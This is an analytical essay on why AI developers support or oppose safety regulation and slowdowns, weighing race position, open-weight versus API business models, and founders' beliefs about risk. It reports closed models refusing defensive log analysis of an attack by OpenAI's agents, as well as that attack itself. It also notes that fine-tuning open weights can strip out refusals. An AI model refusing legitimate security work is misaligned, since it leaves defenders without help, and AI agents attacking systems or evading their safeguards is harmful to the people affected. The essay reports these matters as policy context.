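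California's S.B. 53 reduces this effect by exempting developers below its revenue threshold from most of its duties. A leader that wanted to keep newcomers out would have objected to that exemption, as the large companies' trade groups did, but Anthropic supported the bill with the exemption in place. The theory therefore explains little of Anthropic's support, although the law could still burden a struggling large developer more than a thriving one.

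The theory can also give a leader a reason to oppose a slowdown. Salop and Scheffman include research races among the ways to raise rivals' costs, because a less efficient competitor may have to match each increase in the leader's spending. A developer that can outspend everyone else may prefer to keep racing.

### Measures that widen the gap and measures that close it

The effect of restraint depends heavily on the measure chosen, as a simple invented example shows. Suppose a leader scores 160 on a capability index, a follower scores 150, and each normally gains 12 points a year. The table shows their scores after one year under different rules. The last column shows how long the leader would take, at its current speed, to cover the gap between them.

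| Measure | Leader | Follower | Gap in points | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 172 | 162 | 10 | 10 |
| Compliance cost that slows only the follower, by a quarter | 172 | 159 | 13 | 13 |
| Everyone progresses at half speed | 166 | 156 | 10 | 20 |
| Nobody may exceed 160 | 160 | 160 | 0 | 0 |

The compliance cost widens the gap because the leader can afford it and the follower can't. The cap on speed leaves the gap in points unchanged but doubles the follower's lag in time, so the leader can sell the better model for longer. Under the halt, the follower keeps improving until it catches up after ten months. A halt on releases alone would be better for the leader, which could keep improving its next model in private.

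The 2023 pause letter asked developers to stop training only those systems stronger than GPT-4. OpenAI did not pause, but the following year gives a rough idea of what happens when the top score stands still. GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index, the research group Epoch AI's combined score from many tests, for about a year after its release. In the scores published with Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Meta's best model trailed GPT-4 by 17 points in the spring of 2023. By April 2024, Meta trailed the same GPT-4 model by 7 points, and Anthropic had slightly passed GPT-4.

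Epoch AI calculated that from January 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. The six-month halt that the letter requested would have erased that lead if open-weight developers had kept up their pace.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how a developer's position affects the risks it chooses to take. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

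A team receives 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster, where e stands for enmity. At an enmity of 0, the team doesn't mind which team wins safely, and at 1, it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that all the teams know one another's capabilities and that the leader is ahead of the next team by a gap Δ. To overtake a leader that has chosen safety s, the follower must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ. Its expected payoff is then about s − Δ. If it holds back, the leader wins and the follower can expect s(1 − e). Holding back is at least as good when

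s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), or s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader can therefore be as careful as Δ/e without tempting the follower to overtake it. If the gap is larger than the enmity, the leader can be completely safe. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither team can do better by changing only its own choice.

With a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.8, the leader's safety is 0.25, so the chance of disaster is 75 percent. Tripling the gap to 0.6 reduces that chance to 25 percent, while halving the enmity to 0.4 and keeping the gap at 0.2 reduces it to 50 percent. The leader wins in each case, but the follower's threat to overtake determines how much risk the leader takes.

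A wider gap therefore benefits a follower that is certain to lose, because the leader then wins more safely. In the example, tripling the gap raises the follower's expected payoff from 0.05 to 0.15. A pause that closes the gap and then expires makes the resumed race more dangerous, because the leader has less room for precautions. A developer that cares about safety could thus oppose a temporary pause if it leads, or accept a rule that preserves the leader's advantage if it follows.

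The paper does not model regulation, but we can add a law that sets a minimum safety level of 0.5 for everyone, keeping the gap at 0.2 and enmity at 0.8. Since the follower cannot go below 0.5, the leader can raise its safety to 0.7 and still win. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.70, and the follower's rises from 0.05 to 0.14, so the leader gains five times as much. If enmity were 1, the follower would gain nothing and have no reason to support the law.

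When each team knows only its own capability, Armstrong and colleagues find that a team's safety level rises in proportion to that capability, up to total safety, so the teams furthest behind take the greatest risks. Adding teams usually raises the danger. With an enmity of 0.5, a μ of 1 and capabilities known to all, the paper's formula gives a 42 percent chance of disaster for two teams and 67 percent for five. The race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, which lowers the chance for five teams to 60 percent. By this reasoning, public rankings of AI models add to the danger, though they also allow a test of the position explanation.

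The model leaves out most of what would decide a real company's stance. Each team's capability is fixed, so no team can catch up, and the model would have to be extended to include a pause. The race has a single finish line, with no revenue before it, and safety always slows a team down and never attracts customers. The paper acknowledges other simplifications, including that all teams feel the same enmity toward each other and know exactly how risky their choices are. The model supports the claim that a narrow lead and enmity between teams reduce caution, but its percentages are not forecasts for actual developers.

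### Who led, and when

The table below shows each developer's rank among these five companies and its stance at four dates. Scores for 2023 to 2025 come from the Epoch Capabilities Index, and those for 2026 come from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which uses a different scale. The 2024 scores come from a later edition of Epoch AI's index, except Meta's, which comes from the edition used for 2023 and 2025.

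| Developer | Spring 2023 | August 2024 | Summer 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1st (125.8); proposed a licence | 2nd (129.1); opposed S.B. 1047 | 1st (150.0); sought preemption | Joint 1st (53); supported pacing |
| Anthropic | 2nd (121.5); did not sign pause letter | 1st (130.0); qualified approval of S.B. 1047 | 4th (143.8); supported S.B. 53 | Joint 1st (53); proposed pacing |
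| Google | 3rd (114.6); did not sign pause letter | 4th (127.1); opposed S.B. 1047 unless amended | 3rd (146.2); sought preemption | 5th; supported stricter standards |
| Meta | 4th (109.0); did not sign pause letter | 3rd (127.7); opposed S.B. 1047 | 5th (132.7); sought preemption | 3rd (48); rejected a coordinated slowdown |
| xAI | No model; Musk signed pause letter | No score; Musk supported S.B. 1047 | 2nd (147.4); silent on S.B. 53 | 4th; Musk supported pacing |

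Several of these ranks are uncertain. Google's 2023 score belongs to PaLM, a model it had not released. xAI launched Grok-2 in August 2024, but Epoch AI's score is for a December version. The uncertainty ranges of the leading models in 2024 overlap so much that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were effectively level. Google's rank in September 2026, behind two Chinese developers and the other four American ones, also reflects only one moment. By November, Google was releasing its Gemini 4 models in quick succession, according to Artificial Analysis (2026).

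The choice of index can also change the order. Epoch AI warns that a specialised model may score low on its index even if it is very capable in its own field. The Arena, which ranks models by having people compare their answers and vote, put xAI second in March 2026, 8 points behind Anthropic and 14 ahead of OpenAI, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). On Epoch AI's index, xAI's best model that April was about 12 points behind OpenAI's, a wide gap on that scale. A theory that depends on the difference between second and fourth place is therefore hard to test, but it is much clearer that OpenAI was at or near the front at all four dates.

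### The leaders' changing stances

OpenAI is the most useful company to follow over time because its stance changed so much while its rank barely moved. Rank alone therefore can't explain the changes. When Altman proposed a licence in May 2023, OpenAI had the highest-scoring model. When it opposed S.B. 1047 in August 2024, it was less than a point from first place. It was first again when it sought preemption in 2025, and near the front when it endorsed audits in Illinois in May 2026.

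The position explanation is stronger when it accounts for OpenAI's shrinking lead. In 2023 OpenAI was clearly ahead, and a licence for the most capable systems might have delayed companies trying to catch up. By August 2024 several rivals had caught up, so a licence requirement that started below OpenAI's level would have kept out fewer of its main competitors. This fits OpenAI's move from supporting licensing to opposition, but not its later support for audits, which came when its rivals were just as close. In January 2026 the Artificial Analysis index gave OpenAI 50 points, Anthropic 49 and Google 48, as The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked* reported.

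S.B. 1047 also differed from a barrier to entry because its duties would have fallen first on whichever developers scaled up fastest. The bill's threshold was 10^26 computing operations, about five times what Epoch AI estimates GPT-4 used. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, used an estimated 3.8 × 10^26 operations, while Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released the same month, used an estimated 3.3 × 10^25. If the two companies were already planning training runs of roughly those sizes in August 2024, OpenAI had more to lose from the bill than Anthropic did, even though their models were about equally capable. Outsiders can't see those plans, and the estimates are rough, but a difference in expected burden explains the companies' split over the bill better than their rank in the race does.

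Anthropic's path to the front was uneven. On Epoch AI's index, it was second in 2023, narrowly first in the summer of 2024, and fourth in the summer of 2025, about 6 points behind OpenAI. It supported S.B. 53 at that low point. If its support for state laws had depended on its position, falling to fourth should have weakened that support, particularly for a law whose revenue threshold spared smaller companies. This is weak evidence against that explanation, however, because the law placed little burden on Anthropic.

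Anthropic's call for pacing fits the position explanation better. In June 2026 its Claude Fable 5 model took first place on the index by one point, the company's first lead there since 2024, according to ProPakistani. A later edition put OpenAI ahead by a fraction of a point, so the two were nearly level. Three months later Amodei proposed that all developers slow down together, a stronger form of restraint than any state law Anthropic had backed. If everyone slowed equally, Anthropic and OpenAI would keep their lead for longer.

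OpenAI supported the proposal as well. *美国AI减速论暗战背后，又为中国设下“鸿门宴”* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, argues that slower release cycles would give both companies more time to earn money from their existing models. Salop and Scheffman's theory allows for such a shared gain. They show that higher costs for everyone can raise a whole industry's profits if barriers keep newcomers out and customers have few alternatives. The second condition is doubtful while customers can turn to cheap open-weight models that are only months behind.

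The timing doesn't establish Anthropic's motive, and its conduct after losing the lead would be better evidence. If it fell well behind and still wanted a slowdown that kept it there, its position in the race would be a poor explanation for its stance.

### xAI and Meta

Meta and xAI ranked third and fourth in September 2026 and disagreed about pacing. Commentators attributed both positions to the companies being behind. Barmann (2026) wrote in *You Know Who Doesn't Want the AI Race to Slow Down* that Zuckerberg opposed a slowdown because it would stop Meta from catching up. According to a commentary in Huxiu, Musk favoured one because it would give xAI time to catch up. Each explanation is plausible alone, but together they show that being behind doesn't predict whether a company will support a slowdown.

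They can both be right only if the companies expected different effects from the same measure, possibly because Meta was catching up with the leaders while xAI was falling behind. In Epoch AI's later edition, the score of Meta's best model rose from 133.0 in April 2025 to 154.6 in April 2026. xAI's rose from 147.1 in July 2025 to 148.9 in April 2026, while the top score rose from 150.0 in August 2025 to 161.3 in April 2026. A company that is gaining quickly on the leaders loses that advantage if everyone has to slow down, whereas one that is falling behind may welcome a slowdown because it stops the gap from growing.

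Explaining companies' positions on restraint by their momentum instead of their rank accounts for the disagreement in 2026, but it fits earlier cases less well. When Musk supported S.B. 1047 in August 2024, xAI was rising fast. It had no model in the spring of 2023 and was in second place by the summer of 2025. If momentum were the explanation, a company rising that fast would have opposed restraint, as Meta did in 2026. The Arena ranking also casts doubt on whether xAI was falling back in early 2026.

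Meta's record is easier to reconcile with its position in the race. It trailed at every date in the table and resisted nearly every rule that would have imposed compliance costs on it. It then opposed a slowdown while it was gaining ground. But Meta also published its models' weights for most of this period, which gave it a separate reason to resist many of the same rules. xAI's owner sold computing capacity to Anthropic, so Meta and xAI also had different business interests.

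### Buying time or fearing the danger

A trailing developer that supports a slowdown may fear a catastrophe, or it may want time to catch up. The measures it supports can help distinguish these motives. A developer that only wants time would probably favour a halt to frontier development and oppose rules that apply equally to its own models. One that fears a catastrophe would probably also accept some rules that do not help it catch up.

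Musk's support for the 2023 pause letter is weak evidence of his motives, because xAI had no model for a pause to stop. He founded the company soon afterwards, which makes it look more likely that he wanted time to catch up, although he could also have acted out of fear, trusting his own caution more than other people's. His support for S.B. 1047 is better evidence of belief, because the bill would not have stopped the leaders from advancing while xAI caught up, and it would have applied to xAI's own large models. Six months after his endorsement, xAI released Grok 3, which was trained with an estimated 3.5 × 10^26 operations, more than three times the bill's threshold. Even so, Musk's endorsement was a social media post, which required little of him.

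Another test of the catch-up motive is whether a developer still supports restraint once it reaches the front. xAI ranked second in the summer of 2025 and stayed silent on S.B. 53 and the RAISE Act. Musk spoke up for pacing later, when the company ranked fourth. This fits the catch-up motive, but xAI also signed the safety chapter of the EU code in 2025, when it ranked near the top and could have refused the whole code as Meta did.

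A sharper test of developers' motives would be whether they would accept a rule that slowed them all by the same proportion, with outside checks on how much computing each one used. Their ranking would stay roughly the same, so a trailing developer that wanted only to catch up would have no reason to accept. One that feared the danger would still have a reason, if it could tolerate a rival winning. A company struggling to pay for its next model might also accept, because a slower race would cost less.

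## Business models: open weights, paid access and chips

Meta's resistance to costly rules could come from trailing its competitors or from publishing its model weights. If the business model is the cause, a company will fight rules that threaten its income and tolerate rules it can follow cheaply, whether it leads or trails.

### What the same rule costs different sellers

A developer that sells access to its model through an API can block a customer, replace the model overnight or switch it off when a regulator orders a shutdown, but it gives up these powers if it publishes the weights.

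Anyone who downloads the weights can also fine-tune them, which means training them further on additional data. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* points out that Meta trained its Llama models to refuse requests for help with cyberattacks and bomb-making, but probably couldn't stop someone from fine-tuning a downloaded copy to remove the refusals.

A law that makes developers pay for harm their models cause can deter open-weight releases without banning them. In an invented example, two developers each expect to gain $40 million from releasing equally capable models, one through a paid API and the other as open weights. Criminals have a 10 percent chance of finding a way to use each model for attacks that do $20 million of damage a month. The API seller would notice and block the attacks after one month, so its expected bill is $2 million. The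 open-weight developer couldn't withdraw its model, and the attacks would continue for two years. Its expected bill is $48 million, which is more than it expects to gain, so it will not publish the weights.

Requiring approval before release also affects the two kinds of developer differently. An API seller that misses a danger during testing can fix the model later, but an open-weight developer can't fix copies that people have already downloaded. It also has to test for the ways other people might modify the model.

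Chip makers pay nothing when a developer writes a safety plan, but they lose sales if developers train less. If developers spent $100 billion a year on chips, 60 percent of it for training, a slowdown that halved training purchases would cut chip makers' sales by $30 billion a year, even if no rule mentioned chips.

| Measure | API seller | Open-weight developer | Chip maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Cost of writing it | About the same | None |
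| Incident reports | Can search its own logs | Depends on what users tell it | None |
| Shutdown duty covering all copies | Can switch off its servers | Cannot comply | Little |
| Liability for altered copies | Small if it keeps the weights | Large and lasting | None |
| Approval before release | Delay, but can repair the model later | Delay, and cannot repair copies | Lost sales if developers train less |
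| Pause in training | Delayed income from new models | Delayed benefits from new models | Lost sales |

### Why a company gives a model away

Training a large model costs millions of dollars, so giving one away makes sense only if the company gains somewhere else. Economists call products complements when people use them together, like printers and ink. If one becomes cheaper, demand for the other rises. A free model can therefore raise demand for the chips and cloud computing needed to run it.

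Meta sells mainly advertising, so it gains less directly from open models. In a 2024 essay quoted by Understanding AI, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta had saved billions of dollars by publishing its server and data centre designs, because suppliers standardised on them. Meta had also benefited from other people's improvements to software it gave away, such as PyTorch, a toolkit for building AI. Zuckerberg expected open models to spread AI's benefits and keep power from concentrating in a few companies. Lina Khan, who chaired the US Federal Trade Commission and had no model to sell, also argued that open models promote competition.

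Giving models away can also weaken competitors by pushing prices down. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, cites two studies that found open-weight models cost 70 to 90 percent less to use than equally capable closed ones. When prices fall, a company that earns little from selling access may lose much less than a rival that depends on those sales. Foster (2025), in *Openness in AI and downstream governance*, calls the commercial motive for openness "strategic market openness" and expects it to last because competition for technological leadership is intense.

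A company can decide whether to release a model's weights by comparing what it could earn from selling access with what openness would add to the rest of its business. If a trailing developer could sell only $200 million of access but would gain $500 million elsewhere from openness, it should release the weights. If its next model could sell $2 billion of access, it should keep that one closed. A company's business model therefore depends partly on its position in the race, so an analyst can't fully separate business model and market position as explanations.

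OpenAI's early history shows that belief and business interest can also be hard to separate. Björkegren recounts that OpenAI published its first language model, GPT-1, released GPT-2 in stages because of concerns about misuse, and kept GPT-3 and most later models closed. OpenAI cited danger, but some observers noted that the secrecy began as the models became commercially useful, and either motive would explain the decision to keep them closed.

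### S.B. 1047, clause by clause

California's S.B. 1047 is a good test of the explanation because its drafters rewrote the clauses that mattered most to open-weight developers. The April 2024 draft of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined a "full shutdown" as stopping a model and all its copies and derivatives on every computer within "a person's" control. It did not say whether that person had to be the developer. It counted any copy of a model, altered or not, as a derivative, and excluded only models trained entirely independently. A retrained model would therefore have remained a derivative even if someone else had spent more on retraining it than the developer had spent on building the original.

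The draft also required developers to guard against people using a model to create a dangerous derivative. A model counted as hazardous even if its dangerous abilities appeared only after experts had fine-tuned it. Opponents feared that companies like Meta would close their models to reduce liability, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*.

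In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) went through the June amendments line by line. The new text exempted copies obtained under a standard licence open to everyone, which is how most developers publish weights, from the shutdown requirement. Developers also no longer had to report incidents involving models outside their control. A model fine-tuned with more than 25 percent of the computing power used to train the original no longer counted as a derivative. Mowshowitz supported the bill but thought the shutdown exemption undermined its safety purpose, because nobody can switch off a model once its weights are published.

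In August the legislature replaced the 25 percent rule with a fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations costing more than $10 million. Under the June rule, the original developer of a model trained with 4 × 10^26 operations would have remained responsible until someone else had added 10^26. The August rule cut that amount by more than two-thirds. Calvin adds in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning would have no duties under the bill.

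| Clause | April 2024 | June 2024 | As passed, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | All copies and derivatives within "a person's" control | Exempts copies under standard open licences | Only copies the developer controls |
| When a fine-tuned copy stops being a derivative | Never | Above 25 percent of the original computing power | At 3 × 10^25 operations costing more than $10 million |
| Standard of safety | "Reasonably exclude" a hazardous capability | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care" |
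| Incident reports | Incidents affecting the model | Only while the developer has control | The model, and derivatives the developer controls |

By August the shutdown clause placed almost no extra burden on open-weight developers, but the limits on release still did. The bill the California Legislature passed prohibited developers from releasing a model if it or a derivative posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, such as a mass-casualty attack. A developer's safety plan had to explain how its tests accounted for later modifications, including the removal of safeguards. Removing a model's refusals takes far less than $10 million of fine-tuning, so the new $10 million threshold did little to relieve developers of the risk that worried them most.

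The words "materially enable" limited developers' liability, because a developer was not responsible for damage that a criminal could have done without the model. Suppose that was half the damage in the invented example. The open-weight developer's expected liability would fall from $48 million to $24 million, which would make releasing the model worthwhile again. The API seller would save only $1 million. An amendment that looks minor to one company can therefore determine whether another releases its model.

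The bill also capped the penalties. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state could seek up to 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. For a model just above the bill's $100 million threshold, the caps were about $10 million and $30 million, though courts could also award damages.

### Whether the objections moved with the text

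If open-weight developers were responding to the burdens the bill would place on them, their objections should have changed as those burdens were reduced. In May 2024 an industry coalition complained in a letter published by the trade group SIIA (2024) that developers would have to build in full shutdown capabilities and might be liable for uses they couldn't control. The June amendments dealt with the complaint about shutdown and part of the complaint about liability.

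In a letter later that month, Meta objected to "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*, and to testing requirements for which no benchmarks existed. GovTech reports that Meta also called the obligations on developers "disproportionate" because developers could be held responsible for how others used their models. That concern was reasonable, since the release ban still covered derivatives. But Llama 3.1, which Meta released in July, was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 operations, less than half the bill's threshold, so Meta was arguing about the burden on its future models.

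On 8 August the browser maker Mozilla (2024), Hugging Face and EleutherAI, a research group that publishes models, wrote jointly to Wiener. They argued that "reasonable assurance" was too vague. They also said a developer could no more guarantee how people would use an open model than the maker of a word processor could guarantee that nobody would write a ransom note with it. They objected to the new regulator's power to change the computing threshold, but did not mention shutdown.

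A week later the amendments replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" and abolished that regulator. Mozilla's *Statement on SB 1047* (2024) welcomed many of the changes but still opposed the bill. In particular, Mozilla feared that the powers of a new Board of Frontier Models over the computing threshold could hurt startups and academics. That objection was weaker than the earlier ones. The final bill let a state agency change the threshold with the board's approval, but it still applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, an amount few startups and no ordinary university laboratory would have come close to spending.

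Mozilla adjusted its specific complaints as the bill's text changed, but the AI Alliance, whose members include Meta, kept its general complaint. In a statement on the possible veto, alliance members wrote that the concerns they had raised in May remained, including the burden on open-source development. Neither group moved to support the bill. Cost explains much of what the open-weight side asked for, but the cost that remained after it won most of those requests doesn't obviously explain its continued opposition.

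The business-model explanation is weaker for companies that sold access to their models. Google and OpenAI could have complied with the shutdown clause on their own servers, but both opposed the bill. OpenAI mentioned open weights only to argue that the federal government should handle the trade-offs between open and closed models. Anthropic, whose business model was similar to OpenAI's, gave the amended bill qualified approval. The bill's audits and release ban would have burdened API sellers, so they had some reason to oppose it, but this doesn't explain why OpenAI and Anthropic took different positions.

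The companies' business models predicted their arguments better than they predicted which side the companies took. Meta's objections focused on open source, while OpenAI's focused on federal authority. Even this is limited evidence, because a company can choose whichever public argument it expects to persuade people.

### Meta's changing release policy

Meta began publishing weights partly by accident. In February 2023 it offered the first Llama model only to approved researchers, but someone leaked the weights within about a week. Björkegren writes that Meta at first tried to have the leaked copies taken down. That July it released Llama 2 for anyone to download. By 2024 people had downloaded Llama models nearly 350 million times.

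In April 2026 Meta reversed this policy with Muse Spark, the first model from its new Superintelligence Labs. People could not download it, and Fortune (2026) reported that they could use it mainly inside Meta's own products. The same day, Zuckerberg promised new open models in the Muse family, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). By July Meta was offering a newer version, Muse Spark 1.1, to outside developers through an API, Fortune (2026) reported.

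Meta returned to open weights on 10 August. It released Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0, a licence that lets people use, alter and sell their own versions, and promised to publish the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* attributed the return to commercial pressure from the surging cost of running AI and from business customers who wanted control over their models. Zuckerberg published an essay that set Meta apart from companies with closed models, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). Reuters' *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) reported that he also called for lower US barriers to open models so that they could compete with Chinese ones.

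In October, Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced the promised weights. The model has 816 billion parameters and can run on high-end desktop computers, outside Meta's control. It appears to be version 1.2. Meta had already released version 1.3, which ranked third in September, so it was giving away an older model and keeping its best one closed.

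| Date | Model | Access |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Llama | Weights for approved researchers, then leaked |
| July 2023 | Llama 2 | Open weights |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 | Open weights |
| April 2026 | Muse Spark | Closed, mainly in Meta's products |
| July 2026 | Muse Spark 1.1 | Closed, with an API |
| August 2026 | Muse Glimmer | Open weights, Apache 2.0 |
| October 2026 | Muse Spark Open | Open weights |

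Only some Muse models are open. This fits the view that Meta weighs revenue from selling access against the other gains from publishing a model. Meta closed its best model once that model was good enough to compete for paying customers, and published models that were less valuable to sell.

Meta's stance on restraint didn't visibly change with its release policy. While it published Llama, it opposed S.B. 1047 and refused to sign the EU code. While its main model was closed, trade groups representing it opposed the audits in Illinois's S.B. 315, and Meta signed a public letter defending open weights. After it started publishing again, it rejected a coordinated slowdown. If compliance costs had determined its stance, Meta should have become more tolerant of such rules between April and August 2026.

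This is weak evidence against the business-model explanation. Four months is a short time for a large company to change its lobbying, and Meta had promised from the first day to publish more weights, so its lawyers would have been planning for open models throughout. Trade groups also represent many companies.

The wording of a rule seems to have mattered more. In 2025, when Meta still published its models, it mildly praised California's S.B. 53, which required plans and reports but did not make developers recall copies of their models or prevent others from altering them. Meta softened when the measure became easier for an open-weight developer to comply with. This fits the explanation, although S.B. 53 was easier for other developers too.

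### Nvidia and the July 2026 letter

Nvidia's interest is simpler than any developer's. It benefits whenever another model creates demand for chips, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) explains, whether the model is open or closed and whoever built it. Open weights add buyers because companies that run models themselves must buy or rent hardware. The South Korean news site iNews24 (2026) links this interest to Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's wariness of slowing AI development, and notes that Meta is one of Nvidia's main customers.

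In July 2026 Chinese open-weight models were improving quickly, and US officials were considering restrictions on them. On 24 July a coalition led by Nvidia and Microsoft published a letter urging policymakers to promote open weights (Fortune, 2026). Microsoft had organised the letter, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). Microsoft rents out computing through its cloud business, so it too can earn money from models it did not build.

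The letter reproduced in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) concedes that developers lose control of weights once they release them and that altered versions are hard to trace. It still opposes prohibition, arguing that defenders need models as capable as those of attackers and that outsiders can inspect open models for flaws. It asks the government to avoid "premature restrictions" and to give startups and researchers more access to computing power. It also defends distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, but accepts legal action against unlawful copying.

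Meta and Palantir were among the first signatories. Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend. Anthropic did not sign, but by 3 August more than 270 companies and organisations had, including Amazon, Mistral, Hugging Face, Mozilla, Andreessen Horowitz, the chip makers AMD and Intel, and SpaceX, which owns xAI.

Chip makers, cloud companies and open-weight developers all signed, as one would expect from their business models. Google and OpenAI also signed, even though they could lose income from paid access if good open models turn AI into a cheap commodity. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) pointed out that their signatures left Anthropic alone in defending a business model on which all three companies depended.

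Both companies also publish some weights, Google through its Gemma models and OpenAI through gpt-oss. The letter did not bind signatories to release anything, and refusing to sign might have offended customers and officials. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, met Fortune the day before publication and spoke in favour of broad access, but he did not directly oppose a ban on Chinese models (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's late signature is therefore weak evidence of what it would do if open weights seriously threatened its sales.

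Anthropic's refusal suits its business, since it sells access to its models and was preparing to go public. But in a post of 27 July, the company denied ever having sought a ban on open weights, and Amodei called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He also rejected the restriction that would have helped Anthropic most directly, a ban on US businesses using Chinese models, arguing that it would protect American companies without stopping criminals.

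Amodei supported tighter controls on chip exports to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. These measures would also help Anthropic. Distillation lets competitors benefit from what Anthropic sells, and the tests would be easier for a company that can repair its model afterwards. His position is consistent with both concern about misuse and commercial interest. His rejection of a ban is only mild evidence against pure self-interest, because Anthropic gave up nothing it already had.

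Amodei's factual disagreement with the signatories was about whether open access helps defenders more than attackers. He expected biology to favour attackers, because a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while vaccines and other defences take years. The signatories had a good example from cybersecurity. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the logs of the attack by OpenAI's agents, commercial closed models refused to help for security reasons, so it used open models that it could run itself. Amodei could be right about biology and the signatories about cybersecurity, in which case a rule for open weights would have to depend on which dangerous abilities a model has.

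### Mistral and Moonshot

The French developer Mistral publishes weights, as Meta does, but signed the EU code that Meta refused, which shows that publishing weights didn't force a company to reject the code. The code doesn't require developers to retrieve other people's copies of their models, and an open-weight developer can comply with most of it. Mistral may also have committed itself to less than Meta would have, because the safety chapter covers only the most capable models. Mistral also has government backing, which may have affected its decision.

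Moonshot, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing the model, though no rule required it to. If the model lost useful abilities as a result, the removal would be stronger evidence that Moonshot supports restraint than a signature on a letter.

Moonshot's motive for filtering the training data is uncertain. The company may have feared misuse, or it may have wanted to discourage the US from restricting Chinese models, which US officials were considering in July 2026. Either way, releasing the weights openly pushed Moonshot toward a precaution it could complete before release, because it couldn't monitor the model once people had downloaded it.

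### Where the explanation works

A company's business model is most useful for predicting its stance on measures that depend on controlling a model after release. Duties to shut down every copy of a model, liability for altered versions and restrictions on publishing weights all burden open-weight developers far more than companies that sell API access, and open-weight developers resisted all three. Business model also predicts that a chip maker will accept safety plans more readily than a slowdown in training.

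Business model predicts much less about developers' positions on safety plans, incident reports and audits, which cost developers similar amounts however they release their models. API sellers disagreed among themselves about S.B. 1047, and open-weight developers disagreed among themselves about the EU code. Business model also explains little about positions on preemption unless the state laws treat open weights differently. It doesn't explain why a company that sells access would want a slowdown, which would delay its own new products as well as everyone else's.

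Developers' reactions to the mandatory tests that Amodei proposed would distinguish business motives from other motives better than the July letter did. If the tests examined only the model as released, open-weight developers could pass them at about the same cost as API sellers, so their business model would give them no special reason to object. Open-weight developers' costs would rise sharply if the tests also covered what outsiders could do by fine-tuning the model. An open-weight developer that opposed both versions equally would therefore need a reason other than its business model.

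## Founders' beliefs about risk

A developer may also oppose a safety test because its founder thinks the danger is small, or support one because its founder fears a catastrophe. The best evidence of these beliefs is what founders said before they had a product to sell, which for some dates back to 2015.

### How a founder's belief reaches the company

A founder who chooses a company's purpose also influences who joins it. Hobart (2026), in *Understanding Anthropic*, recalls that he was slow to see Anthropic as a serious business because it looked like a more cautious and less commercial OpenAI. People who cared mainly about money had little reason to choose such a company, but that has become less true. By August 2026 Anthropic's revenue was reportedly running at $70 billion a year, so someone with no interest in safety could have excellent reasons to work there or invest.

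Investors have had limited power to change Amodei's mind. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei can't always have his way* (Olson, 2026) argues that Anthropic wants Wall Street's money without giving investors much say. The Information interviewed investors and employees for a profile of Amodei, published in Chinese as 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026). When a director suggested advertising AI's potential benefits for drug discovery, Amodei immediately refused because he thought the stakes were existential. One investor described him as more like a religious leader than a chief executive.

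Employees can also push a company. In the summer of 2026 more than 1,100 AI workers signed a letter asking the US government to help pace AI development, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, according to The AI Daily Brief. But employees' stated motives aren't always reliable. Amodei asks recruits to tell the employers they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that recruits who want to fit in may name such a practice whether or not it mattered to them.

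A founder's beliefs affect both r, the chance of catastrophe, and W, the value of the future if a rival wins, in the decision rule. A founder who dreads a particular rival's victory may therefore respond to the risk of catastrophe by building AI faster.

### What founders said before they had a product

In *Machine intelligence*, a two-part blog post published in 2015 before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He wanted governments to regulate it, with a new agency doing so in the US. Under his proposal, developers would show regulators what their systems could do, and beyond a certain point might have to let outsiders review their code. *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'* (Galef, 2015) reports that Altman told a conference that June that AI would probably end the world, but that there would be great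 companies in the meantime.

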